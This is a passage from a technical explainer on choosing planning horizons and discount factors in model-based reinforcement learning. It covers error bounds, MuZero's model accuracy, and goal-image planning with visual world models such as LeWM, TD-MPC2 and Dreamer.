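| Errors grow, as when a balanced pole starts to tip | 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 11.6 |

In practice, the error added at each step also tends to grow, because the model learned from real states and its predicted states resemble them less and less. Training the model over several consecutive steps, as MuZero does, counters this growth up to the number of steps unrolled in training.

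### Why an intermediate depth can be best

Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning*, prove a bound that separates a planner's error into three parts. Their agent searches over subgoals and counts each as one step, but the reasoning also applies to ordinary actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the option chosen by a search of depth H falls short of the best one by at most

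$$2\left[\gamma^H \varepsilon_V + \frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_M + c\,R_H\sqrt{\frac{\log(m/\delta)}{N}}\right]$$

The leaf-value bias is γ^H ε_V, where ε_V is the largest error in the leaf value. It shrinks with depth, as the previous section showed. The model bias adds up ε_M over all H steps, where ε_M is the most that the model's errors in one step can shift a plan's value. The sampling error depends on the number of options m, the largest return R_H possible within H steps, and the number of visits N to the least-visited option at the current state. Quadrupling N halves this error. The proof assumes this rate, and the constant c is unspecified.

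With ε_M and N fixed, the bound is a constant plus a multiple of γ^H, so it is lowest at either the shallowest or the deepest search depth. An intermediate depth is best only if the model's error grows with depth, as expected when errors compound.

Let e_k be the model's error on the k-th imagined step, and leave sampling error aside. Going from depth H to H + 1 changes the expression in brackets by

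$$\gamma^H\left[e_{H+1} - (1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_V\right]$$

An extra step therefore helps as long as the model's error on that step is smaller than the leaf value's error divided by the discount horizon. For example, if γ = 0.9 and the leaf value's error is ε_V = 1, the limit is 0.1. If the model's error starts at 0.015 and grows by 0.015 with each step, it reaches 0.090 on the sixth step and 0.105 on the seventh, so the best depth is 6.

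| Search depth | Leaf-value bias | Model bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 1.07 |

In this example, a 20-step search has a worse guarantee than a one-step search. The curve is fairly flat near its lowest point, so a depth of 5 or 8 gives a guarantee close to the best one.

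### Planning with a smaller discount than the goal's

Some planners have no leaf value because they compute all their values inside the model. For these, the designer can instead lower the planning discount and still measure success with the evaluation discount. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain why this can improve the agent's behaviour even when computation is unlimited. Their agent builds its model from how often each action led to each next state, then computes the best policy as if the model were correct.

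A small example shows how such an agent can go wrong. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0.5. After either action, the agent has a 50% chance of reaching a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step. Otherwise it reaches a bad state, which gives no reward. A is better by 0.5 at every γ. The agent doesn't know the probabilities, so it tries each action five times.

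In about 38% of such samples, B reaches the good state more often than A by chance. At γ = 0.99, reaching the good state is worth 99, so a lead of one try in five is worth about 20. This outweighs the real difference of 0.5, and the agent picks B in all of these samples. At γ = 0.7, reaching the good state is worth only 2.3, so B needs a lead of at least two tries, which happens 17% of the time. At γ = 0.5, it needs a lead of at least three, which happens 5% of the time.

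With 50 tries of each action, the error rate at γ = 0.7 falls to about 2%. At γ = 0.99 it is still 46%, because the agent multiplies even a small accidental lead by 99.

A low γ can make an agent choose the worse action when the difference between the actions is real. If B reached the good state 60% of the time and A 50%, B would be the better action at any γ above about 0.83, but an agent planning at γ = 0.7 would choose A however much data it had.

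### Fewer policies to choose from

In machine learning, a *regulariser* is anything that keeps a system from fitting chance patterns in its data, often by limiting what it can choose from. Jiang and colleagues prove that a lower γ does this for a planner by shrinking the set of policies available to it. With the rewards fixed, this set contains every policy that is optimal for at least one possible set of transition probabilities.

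At γ = 0, the collection contains only the policy that takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state (assuming no ties). Raising γ can add policies but never removes any. Near γ = 1, unless every state offers the same highest reward, the collection contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) of the |A|^|S| possible policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For 10 states and 2 actions, this guarantees 256 of the 1,024 policies, although the paper describes the bound as almost all possible policies.

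The proof that raising γ never removes a policy works by slowing the world down. Suppose a policy is optimal in some world at γ = 0.9. The proof changes that world so that, at each step, the state stays the same with a probability of about 91% and otherwise moves as before. Each move then takes eleven steps on average. At γ = 0.99, every policy in the slowed world has exactly ten times its value in the original world at γ = 0.9, so the same policy is still optimal.

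A planner with little data and a high γ has many policies to choose from, and some will look good only by chance in the sampled data. In tests with 2 to 20 samples per state and action, the chosen policy's value in the estimated model kept rising with γ, while its value in the real environment rose at first and then fell. A designer who relies on the estimated value to choose γ will therefore set it too high.

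### A bound with two opposing terms

Jiang and colleagues also bound the loss from planning with γ in a model estimated from n samples of each action in each state. They assume the rewards are known and lie between 0 and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss, measured at the evaluation discount γ_eval, is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{eval}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{eval})(1-\gamma)}\,R \;+\; \frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

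where |Π_γ| is the number of policies in the collection. The part before the plus sign is the cost of short-sightedness. It falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval, and extra data do not affect it. The part after the plus sign is the cost of estimation error, which grows with γ and shrinks with the square root of n.

In a problem with 10 states, 2 actions, rewards of up to 1, and γ_eval = 0.99, planning at γ = 0.9 with 20 samples per state and action gives a loss bound of about 207 at 95% confidence. Short-sightedness contributes about 90 and estimation error about 117, counting all 1,024 policies. The bound is useless as a guarantee because no policy can lose more than 100 in this problem.

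The bound is also a poor guide for choosing γ. With the same count of policies, it is lowest at γ = 0 unless there are more than about 109 samples per state and action, yet agents with far less data do better at higher values of γ. But the bound does explain why performance first rises and then falls as γ increases, and why the peak moves towards higher γ as data accumulate.

A second version of the bound also covers rewards estimated from data. It replaces the count of policies with a measure of how well the policies' values can fit random noise. Jiang and colleagues found that this measure rose with γ in 10,000 random problems, but did not prove that it always does.

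### The best discount in 1,000 random problems

To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 problems with 10 states and 2 actions, in which each action could lead to 5 of the 10 states. They set the evaluation discount at 0.99. For each problem, they drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories of ten random actions, or an average of 2.5 to 25 samples per state and action. They then planned with eleven values of γ from 0 to 0.99 and recorded which value produced the plan with the smallest loss in the real problem.

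The average best γ rose with the amount of data but stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. Those values correspond to discount horizons of about 1.7 to 2.9 steps, compared with an evaluation horizon of 100. The best γ also rose with the amount of data within nearly every individual problem.

The same pattern appeared in a tree search on RockSample, a task in which a rover must find out which rocks are worth sampling. Jiang and colleagues gave the search 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated trajectories per decision and varied the planning depth up to 20 steps. An intermediate depth was best in each case, and the best depth increased with the number of trajectories. The simulator was exact, so the limit on useful depth came from sampling error.

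Values of γ as low as 0.4 to 0.65 probably reflect the structure of the random problems, where each action can send the agent to any of half the states. An early mistake therefore has little lasting effect, and planning far ahead helps little. With such a low γ, the agent in the corridor from the first section would miss the larger reward every time.

### What short-sighted planning costs when the model is correct

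Jiang, Singh and Tewari addressed this difference between problems in 2016 with a bound on what an agent loses by planning at too low a γ in a correct model. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate it with γ_B, the Blackwell discount factor from the second section, as the evaluation discount:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{u\,\kappa\,(\gamma_B-\gamma)}{(1-\gamma_B)\,\bigl(1-\gamma_B(1-u)\bigr)}$$

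Here κ is the largest difference in value between any two states under the policy that is optimal at γ, and u, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the next state's probability that a change of action can shift. If actions don't affect the next state, u is zero and even an agent with γ = 0 loses nothing. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system whose current suggestions don't affect the outcome of later ones.

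With γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and rewards of up to 1, κ can be at most 10. If κ = 10 and u = 1, the bound is 90, the same as the loss from short-sightedness in the previous calculation. If no two states differ in value by more than 1 (κ = 1), the bound drops to 9. Reducing u has less effect. With κ = 1, the bound is still 8.3 at u = 0.1 and 4.5 at u = 0.01. A designer judging whether a short horizon is safe should therefore first check how much the values of states can differ.

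Lefebvre and Durand measured the real loss in 10,000 random problems much like those in the 2015 experiment. On average, planning in the correct model at γ = 0 lost roughly 4% of the optimal value or less. This supports the suspicion that foresight helps very little in random problems of this kind.

### When the agent can't observe the full state

Lefebvre and Durand then hid part of the state from the agent by merging the 10 states of each problem into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 observations. As the number of observations decreased, the Blackwell discount factor tended to fall, and the loss from a low γ shrank. With a single observation, the agent cannot tell any states apart, and γ = 0 is enough to find its best policy.

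These losses are relative to the best the agent could do with the observations it had. Merging states therefore reduced the extra benefit of looking further ahead without making the agent perform better. An agent that can't tell where it is has fewer ways to use a long plan.

A second experiment used PPO, which learns without a world model, to train agents to balance a pole on a cart. With accurate sensors, the highest discount factor, 0.98, gave the best results. With moderate sensor noise (a standard deviation of 0.1), a lower discount factor could do better. With a standard deviation of 1, no discount factor worked. This evidence is suggestive, since the experiment covered only one task and trained ten agents for each combination of noise level and discount factor.

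These results seem to conflict with Cooper and Velasquez's experiments in the second section, where a higher γ helped agents that could not see a hidden fact. Those agents could combine observations over time and accept a short-term loss to get more, which made patience worthwhile. The agent in the merged-state problems saw only its latest observation and had no memory of earlier ones. A designer whose agent has noisy sensors should consider giving it a memory before lowering γ.

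### Longer horizons as data accumulate

An agent that keeps learning can raise its planning discount factor as it collects data. In the 2015 bound, if the number of candidate policies stays fixed, the best discount horizon grows with the square root of the number of samples until it reaches the evaluation horizon, so four times the data doubles the best horizon below that limit. The best horizon grew more slowly in the experiment with random problems, where ten times the data less than doubled it.

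Data from related tasks can help too. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, study an agent that faces a series of tasks with the same rewards and similar transition probabilities. For each new task, the agent blends a model estimated from that task's data with the average of the models from earlier tasks. After many tasks, the weight on the earlier average is about

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 m + 1}$$

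where m is the number of samples per state and action in the new task, and σ is the most that any transition probability differs from its average over tasks. With σ = 0.1, the earlier tasks get 95% of the weight when m = 5, 50% when m = 100, and 9% when m = 1,000.

Khetarpal and colleagues prove that the average loss falls as the number of tasks grows and the tasks become more similar. In a problem with 10 states, they blended the true average model into the agent's own estimate. Giving the average model more weight lowered the loss and raised the best γ, even with only five samples per state and action. A robot that has already worked in twenty similar warehouses can therefore plan further ahead on its first day in a new one than its data from that building alone would justify.

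### Short rollouts that start from real states

An agent that plans in the background, using its model to generate training experience, can also avoid long chains of predictions by starting short simulations from real states. Michael Janner and colleagues introduced this method in 2019 as *model-based policy optimization* (MBPO). The agent stores the real states it has visited. It then picks stored states at random, follows its current policy in the model for a few steps from each, and trains its policy and value function on the results.

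Short imagined rollouts that start from real states can cover every stage of a long task without a long prediction. If a task lasts 1,000 steps and each predicted step adds an error of 0.01, a rollout of the whole task ends with an error of 10. A five-step rollout that starts from a real state 900 steps into the task ends with an error of 0.05.

Janner and colleagues used rollouts of between 1 and 25 steps. On some tasks they used a single step throughout, and on others they lengthened the rollouts as the model improved during training. The most pessimistic version of their theoretical analysis implied that it was best not to use the model at all. However, they measured the model's error and found that it grew slowly as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. When they included this result, the analysis supported using short rollouts.

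Even one-step rollouts don't make the agent short-sighted, because the value function still carries distant rewards back, much as MuZero's value targets do.

Consistent model errors can propagate back in the same way. If the model overstates every reward by 0.01, a value function trained only on its predictions will be too high by 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.99, even if every rollout is one step long. Short rollouts stop predicted states from drifting, but the agent needs real rewards in its training data to correct a constant bias.

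### Different horizons in different states

A model is rarely equally accurate everywhere. A delivery robot's model, for example, may be good in empty corridors and poor near people. Lefebvre and Durand point out that a few states can also cause a very high Blackwell discount factor, and they suggest further research on state-specific discount factors.

One approach is to vary the search depth by applying the rule derived earlier for an extra step to each imagined path separately. The search extends a path while the model's estimated error on the next step is smaller than the leaf value's error divided by the discount horizon. A common way to estimate the model's error is to train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. This misses any error that all the models share.

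The other approach is to give each state its own discount factor γ(s), so that the value of a state is

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma(s_t)\,V(s_{t+1})\right]$$

Because each value still depends only on the next one, the agent doesn't abandon its plans later as a hyperbolic discounter does.

Lowering γ(s) where the model is poor makes an agent cautious only if future rewards are positive, because those states then seem less valuable and the agent tends to avoid them. If future rewards are negative, lowering γ(s) makes the states seem more valuable. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches its goal, and expects a further −10 after the next step. The present state is worth −10.9 at γ(s) = 0.99 but −6 at γ(s) = 0.5, so the robot would favour states where its model is poor. Shortening the search avoids this problem as long as the leaf value is accurate.

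### Where MuZero's model is accurate

The theory so far treats the model's error as a single number or a function of depth. *What model does MuZero learn?* shows that the error also depends strongly on the actions in the plan. The researchers trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft safely) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total rewards the models predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions earned.

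MuZero's predictions a few steps ahead were almost exact for actions the agent chose. The error grew steadily up to the unroll length, which was 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. The learned models weren't fully accurate even for the policy that had generated their data, although MuZero's training is meant to make them value-equivalent.

The researchers also tested the model on every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 in the other two tasks. In all three tasks, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. This pattern seemed to grow stronger with training, possibly because the agent's choices became less varied.

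Models from early in training also evaluated the better policies that the same agent learned later inaccurately, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits what deeper search can achieve, because if the model wrongly predicts that a good plan will fail, searching more of its predicted futures won't reveal that the plan is good.

To test how much this matters for planning, the researchers replaced MuZero's leaf values with random play inside the model, which removed the value function as a source of foresight. They ran the search with and without the policy prior, in both the learned model and the true one.

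| Task | Learned model, no policy prior | Learned model with policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some extent, but far below the true model | Better than the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Better than the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Fails completely | No better than the prior alone |

Even where search with the prior helped, it improved on the prior much less than the same search did in the true model. In Cart Pole, the model's prediction errors were smaller on the paths explored with the prior's guidance than on those explored without it. Besides saving computation, the prior keeps the search among actions for which the model has plenty of data. Like a lower planning discount, it therefore reduces the chance that the planner will choose a plan because of an error in the model, but it can also leave familiar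 long plans available.

The test is harder on the model than MuZero's normal search because the random play could run for up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, far beyond the lengths the models had trained on. Some of the failures may therefore come from compounding error that a learned leaf value would have avoided. The results also don't extend directly to successors such as EfficientZero, which also train the model to match real observations.

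Hamrick and colleagues had found that the performance of unguided search collapsed even with a perfect simulator, which suggested that errors in the value function were the cause. Here the search didn't use the value function, so the failure must have come from the model. When an agent explores actions it has rarely tried, neither the model nor the value function is reliable.

### Will better models make short horizons unnecessary?

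One objection to shortening the horizon is that it is a temporary fix. Under the 2015 theory, the best planning discount rises to the evaluation discount as the amount of data grows without limit. MuZero's Go results also show that a learned model can support long searches almost as well as the real rules.

The objection is sound for an environment with a limited number of fully observed states and plenty of data about all of them, but it is weaker elsewhere. The best search depth depends on the model's error relative to the leaf value's error, and more data usually reduces both. In the earlier example with a best depth of 6, halving both errors improves the agent's decisions but leaves the best depth at 6.

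In unstable environments, even large improvements in model accuracy extend the horizon only a little. When the environment multiplies errors by 1.1 at each step, a model with an error of 0.01 per step reaches a total error of 0.57 after 20 steps. A model ten times as accurate reaches the same total after about 43 steps. Another tenfold improvement would add only about 24 more steps.

Average accuracy can also be misleading, because search favours plans that the model overrates, just as it favours leaves that the value function overrates. If a model is right about 99.9% of plans, a search through a million of them can still choose a bad one, since about a thousand predictions will be wrong. A better model also doesn't reduce sampling error, which limited the RockSample planner even with an exact simulator.

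Another way to plan further ahead is to make each step longer. Wang and colleagues' model predicts the outcome of a whole subgoal at once, so a plan covering dozens of ordinary steps may need only a few predictions. On a route-planning problem with 500 cities and changing profits, their agent earned an average of 31.6, compared with 15.9 for a version that chose subgoals without planning. This comparison shows the value of planning over subgoals, but doesn't measure how much compounding error the longer steps avoid.

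Longer steps also complicate discounting. The agent applies the same discount after every subgoal, however long the subgoal took. If γ is 0.99 per ordinary step and a typical subgoal takes 10 steps, the designer would set the discount per subgoal to about 0.90. But a 5-step subgoal should have a discount of 0.95 and a 15-step subgoal 0.86, so the agent penalizes slow subgoals too little. Wang and colleagues show that this error is small when most subgoals take about the same time.

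### Setting the planning discount or the rollout length

Whether to shorten the search or tune the planning discount depends on where the agent's values come from. If the agent has a value function learned from real experience, the designer should keep γ at the evaluation discount and shorten the search or the rollouts. If the agent computes its values entirely inside the model, the designer should tune the planning discount, because a shorter search would ignore later rewards.

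A developer can choose a search depth or rollout length by testing the model on recorded trajectories it hasn't trained on. The test runs the model from real states along the recorded actions and compares predicted and real rewards after 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The recordings should include some unusual actions, because the search will consider them and the model's errors on them are likely to be larger. A reasonable first guess is the depth at which the model's error per step exceeds the leaf value's error, measured against real returns and divided by the discount horizon. Half and double that depth are worth testing in the real task, since the rule ignores sampling error and counts only the model's reward errors.

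Jiang and colleagues recommend choosing the planning discount γ by cross-validation. They divide the recorded transitions at random into three parts, build a model from two of them, and plan in it with each candidate γ. They then score the resulting policies at the evaluation discount in a second model built from the remaining part. After repeating this so that each part is used once for scoring, they choose the γ with the best average score. Across 10,000 random problems, this method came close to the best fixed γ at every data size, whereas fixed values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 each did poorly at some sizes.

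When data are scarce, the method can overrate short-sighted policies, because a model built from a few transitions makes the world look more predictable than it is. If the two or three best candidates score about the same, a short trial in the real environment is a better way to choose between them.

The designer should repeat these measurements as the dataset grows, for example each time it quadruples. If the best horizon stops rising well below the evaluation horizon, more data of the same kind probably won't help. The agent may not observe the full state, or the recordings may not include the actions that matter.

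Before accepting a low γ, the designer should also check that it won't make the agent ignore an important delayed reward or penalty. The corridor task, for example, requires a γ above 0.891. If cross-validation selects 0.8, the recordings may contain too few complete walks to estimate the corridor's value. In that case, the designer needs more complete walks, or a value function trained on them, before the agent can plan for the reward at the end.

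## Setting the horizon for robots that plan with visual world models

A robot that works from camera images often has no reward to plan for. Instead, its operator gives it a picture of the desired result, such as a block in its target position, and the robot must find motor commands that produce it. Because these commands are continuous, the robot can't search through every action as MuZero does in board games.

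### Planning towards a goal image

Several of the 2026 experiments on this problem build on LeWM, a small world model that Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LeWorldModel*. LeWM learns from recorded images and actions, without rewards. An encoder turns each image into 192 numbers, called its features, and a predictor uses the current features and an action to predict the next image's features rather than its pixels. A second term in the training loss keeps the encoder from giving every image the same features, which would make prediction trivial.

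To plan, the robot encodes the current image and the goal image. It then looks for a sequence of H actions that minimises

$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

where ẑ_H is the predicted list of features after H steps and z_g is the goal's. In terms of the plan score from the first section, there are no rewards along the way and no discount factor, and the leaf value is the negative of the distance to the goal. The designer therefore sets the robot's foresight mainly through H. If the goal is more than H steps away, the planner picks the sequence that ends with features closest to the goal's, even if it leads into a dead end.

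### The cross-entropy method

LeWM's planner searches for this sequence with the *cross-entropy method*:

1. Draw a batch of random action sequences, using a separate bell curve for each number in the sequence.
2. Run every sequence through the model and compute its cost.
3. Keep the sequences with the lowest costs, called the elites.
4. Reset the centre and width of each bell curve to the mean and spread of the elites, and return to step 1.

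Suppose the robot needs a single push of strength 0.8, and the planner starts with a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. It draws pushes of −1.2, −0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6. The best two are 0.5 and 0.9, so the new curve is centred on 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The planner then draws 0.35, 0.52, 0.66, 0.76, 0.83 and 0.98 from this curve. The best two are now 0.76 and 0.83, which moves the centre to 0.795 and shrinks the standard deviation to 0.035.

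The same procedure works for 25 actions with two coordinates each, although the planner then has to fit 50 bell curves. The procedure can fail when there are two good solutions. If half the elites pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average runs into it.

After the last round, the robot carries out the first K actions of the plan, takes a new image, and plans again. This method, called receding-horizon control, limits compounding error because every new plan starts from a real image.

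### Planned steps, executed steps and sequences scored

The designer has to set the number of steps in each plan (H), the number the robot executes before it replans (K), and the number of sequences the planner scores per plan. LeWM's usual search scores 300 sequences per round for 30 rounds, or 9,000 per plan. Each of its planning steps covers five environment steps, so a plan with H = 5 covers 25 environment steps and takes 9,000 × 5 = 45,000 predictions.

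Zu, Przystupa and colleagues (2026), in *Σ-LeWM*, timed this search on a desktop graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 3090:

| Rounds | Sequences scored | Time per plan | Plans per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9,000 | 692 ms | 1.4 |
| 8 | 2,400 | 191 ms | 5.2 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 100 ms | 10.0 |
| 2 | 600 | 54 ms | 18.3 |

An H100, a much more expensive data-centre card, was only about 1.5 times as fast because the model is too small to use the card's full capacity.

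These times limit how often the robot can replan. Suppose it takes 20 environment steps per second and computes its next plan while executing the current one. If it executes all 25 steps, it has 1.25 seconds to plan, which is enough for 30 rounds. If it executes only 5 steps, it has 0.25 seconds, which is enough for 8 rounds but not 30.

### How many sequences to score

*How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SufficientPlan, a method for finding a smaller search that works about as well as the full one. It tests searches in increasing order of size, usually starting from 300 sequences. Each trial runs the small search and the full search from the same starting position towards the same goal. SufficientPlan accepts the first size with a calculated probability of at least 95% that the success rate falls by no more than 2 percentage points. It uses up to 100 episodes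 per size.

One test used INTACT, a model that has learned to guess good actions, on Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. A search of 2,400 action sequences and the full search of 9,000 both succeeded in 96% of the development episodes, although they often chose different actions. On 100 new episodes, the smaller search succeeded in 94% and the full search in 95%.

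The accepted search size ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the full search across 16 combinations of model and task, with an average of 30%. A size that works for one task is a poor guide to another, even with the same model. LeWM needed 13.3% to move a cube with a robot arm but 80% for Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target position.

In 14 of the 16 combinations, success on new episodes was at most 2 points below the full search's. The largest drop was 6 points, for a faster version of LeWM on Push-T. Some drops are likely with this method because testing many sizes in turn makes it more likely that a weak one passes by luck. Li and colleagues note that their 95% criterion doesn't guarantee the result across all the sizes and stopping points they test.

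A larger search can also do worse. On Reacher, INTACT succeeded in 100% of new episodes with 300 sequences but only 85% with 9,000. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Search favours plans that the model overrates, as the previous section described, so the predicted cost can fall while the plan moves away from the training data. INTACT's first guess was already good on this task, so further rounds could improve it only slightly and gave the search more chances to find overrated plans.

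One remedy is to let the robot carry out these misleading plans, add the failures to the training data, and retrain the model. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) does this repeatedly and also retrains the planner each time.

Better features can also reduce the amount of search needed. Zu and colleagues trained Σ-LeWM to predict forwards, and also to relate each state to the one before it and identify the action that connects them. Using the same planner as LeWM, Σ-LeWM succeeded on Push-T 91.2% of the time with 8 rounds of search, compared with 85.2% for LeWM with 30.

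A designer can also save time without changing the plan. Some planners re-encode the current and goal images in every round of search, although neither image changes. Li and colleagues stored the encoded features and reused them, which made a 30-round search 2.45 times as fast.

### How many steps to plan

The trade-off that Maes and colleagues describe in choosing the horizon H applies to any search with a learned model. They list the restriction to short horizons as a limitation of LeWM.

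Zu and colleagues tested horizons of 3, 5, 10 and 15 planning steps, or 15 to 75 environment steps at the usual five per planning step. Σ-LeWM did better than LeWM and two other variants at every horizon on Push-T and the cube task. On Reacher and on TwoRoom, where the agent has to move between two rooms, it showed a gain at 15 steps. These comparisons are between models at the same horizon, so they don't show whether a longer plan is better. Every search had 30 rounds of 300 sequences, so at 15 steps the planner had to fit three times as many numbers as at 5 steps with the same number of samples. If success falls at a long horizon in such a test, the cause may be too little search as well as compounding error.

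Very short plans can fail even if the robot replans often. *Rethinking Actions* (Yang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that starts its search from a learned guess at how a skilled demonstrator would continue the robot's recent movements. The planner was tested on RoboTwin, a simulated two-armed robot, with a limit of 50 steps per episode. When the robot planned and executed 25 steps at a time, it succeeded up to 81.4% of the time. With 10 steps the best result was 44.4%, and with 5 it was 18.7%. The goals were normally 25 steps away, so the planner had to score a 5-step plan by how closely an unfinished movement resembled the finished one. The experiment shortened the plans and made replanning more frequent at the same time, so it doesn't separate the two effects.

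The same researchers then kept both numbers at 25 and moved the goal further away:

| Task | Goal 30 steps away | Goal 50 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 94.4% | 56.9% |
| Cube | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Caddy, a household scene | 81.0% | 54.7% |
| Scene2, a manipulation scene | 77.8% | 48.5% |
| RoboTwin | 59.6% | 20.7% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to the planner's inability to forecast more than 25 steps ahead. But the robot had only 50 steps in every episode. With a goal 30 steps away, it had 20 steps to spare, but with a goal 50 steps away, it had to work as fast as the demonstrator. Some of the decline may therefore come from the deadline. Allowing twice the demonstrator's time at every distance would separate the two causes.

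A goal beyond the planning horizon is also not always out of reach, as the learned cost in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* showed.

### How many steps to execute, and which step to score

Replanning gives the robot fresh images, but it uses computation that could go into a better first plan. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) compares these two uses of computation. With a small search, planning once instead of replanning lowered success from 89.6% to 61.8% in PointMaze, a navigation task, and from 36.1% to 12.5% on Push-T.

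When the single plan came from a larger search, the better method depended on the task. In PointMaze, replanning with a total of 1,920 sequences per episode still solved more episodes than one plan chosen from 9,000 (89.6% against 77.1%). On Push-T, the single large search solved 67.4% of episodes and replanning solved 36.1%. A single search also did better on Push-T when both methods scored the same total number of sequences, solving 70 of 144 episodes against 52. A designer with a fixed amount of computation should therefore test both schedules on the task.

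If the robot executes only part of each plan, scoring plans by their last state can cause endless delay. Suppose the goal is 2 steps away, the planner looks 5 steps ahead, and the robot executes one step before replanning. A plan that waits for 3 steps and then moves reaches the goal by step 5, so it gets the same score as a plan that moves immediately and then stays at the goal. If the planner picks the plan that waits, the robot waits for one step and then faces the same choice again. It may never move, much like the hyperbolic planner in the second section.

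Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, found that this mismatch can make a usable model look poor. Scoring the state at the end of the executed steps, rather than at the end of the plan, repaired performance on Push-T and TwoRoom. Adding up costs along the path substantially repaired performance on a broader set of standard tasks. However, scoring only the executed steps reduces the robot's foresight to K steps unless the score includes an estimate of what comes later.

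Neither change was enough for a version of TwoRoom with a distant door, where moving closer to the goal can take the robot away from the route to it. Planning with any single score, including those with a learned value, succeeded at most 26.5% of the time. Giving the robot intermediate waypoints and a separate controller to reach them raised success to between 78.8% and 92.7%.

### A learned value at the end of a short rollout

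When a task has rewards, the robot can learn a value function and use it to estimate the rewards that come after the plan ends. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) scores each sequence of actions this way, using the plan score from the first section. It searches with an algorithm that is related to the cross-entropy method and gives better sequences more weight, and it takes some of its candidates from a learned policy. It executes only the first action, then starts the next search from the rest of the plan so that it doesn't have to find the same movement again.

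Dreamer, a family of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, plans in the background by training its policy on short imagined sequences of experience. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) explains that a value network estimates the rewards beyond each sequence, which makes the agent less short-sighted.

The default settings of TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, the 2023 version of Dreamer, show how much both rely on the value function:

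| | TD-MPC2, in a task of 500 steps | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined steps | 3 | 15 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.997 |
| Discount horizon | 100 steps | 333 steps |
| Share of total weight on the imagined steps | 3% | 4% |

TD-MPC2 sets its discount horizon to a fifth of the episode's length, with a minimum of 20 steps and a maximum of 200. This rule is a convenient starting point for a designer with no reason to prefer a particular γ.

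The original TD-MPC also changed its search depth during training. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) describes how the agent began with one-step plans and gradually lengthened them, because errors in the untrained model would otherwise have dominated the search.

Planning even three steps ahead can help. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that TD-MPC2, which uses a three-step horizon, did better when it planned than when its policy acted alone. Hansen and colleagues found that TD-MPC2 outperformed DreamerV3, which acts without planning, across 104 continuous control tasks. But the two agents also learn their models differently, so this doesn't show that planning at decision time is better in general.

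Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3, can complete tasks far too long for it to search. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on recorded play of the video game Minecraft, without access to the game itself. It became the first agent to obtain diamonds this way, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Completing a task this long doesn't show that the agent looks that far ahead. At DreamerV3's discount factor, a reward 20,000 steps away would keep less than 10⁻²⁶ of its weight, so an agent with that setting would need nearer rewards or recorded examples to guide its first actions.

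A learned value also ties the agent to the rewards used in training. LeWM has no learned value, but an operator can give it a new goal image without retraining.

### Tree search over short movements

A tree search can cover more time if each branch is a short movement rather than a single motor command. In *WorldPlanner*, Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whole camera images, using about four hours of recordings of a person steering a robot arm through unplanned interactions with objects. A second network learned to propose movements like those in the recordings.

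From each state in the tree, this network proposes several short movements, and the model predicts where each one leads. The search then chooses which branch to follow by the score

$$\frac{V_{total}}{n} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}$$

where V_total is the sum of the branch's results so far, n is its number of visits, N is the number of visits to the state above it, and c controls exploration. To evaluate a new state, WorldPlanner imagines several longer continuations and keeps the highest total reward reached at any point in any of them. If each movement lasted 10 steps, a 200-step plan would require only 20 choices. Like MuZero's policy prior, the proposed movements also keep the search close to familiar actions.

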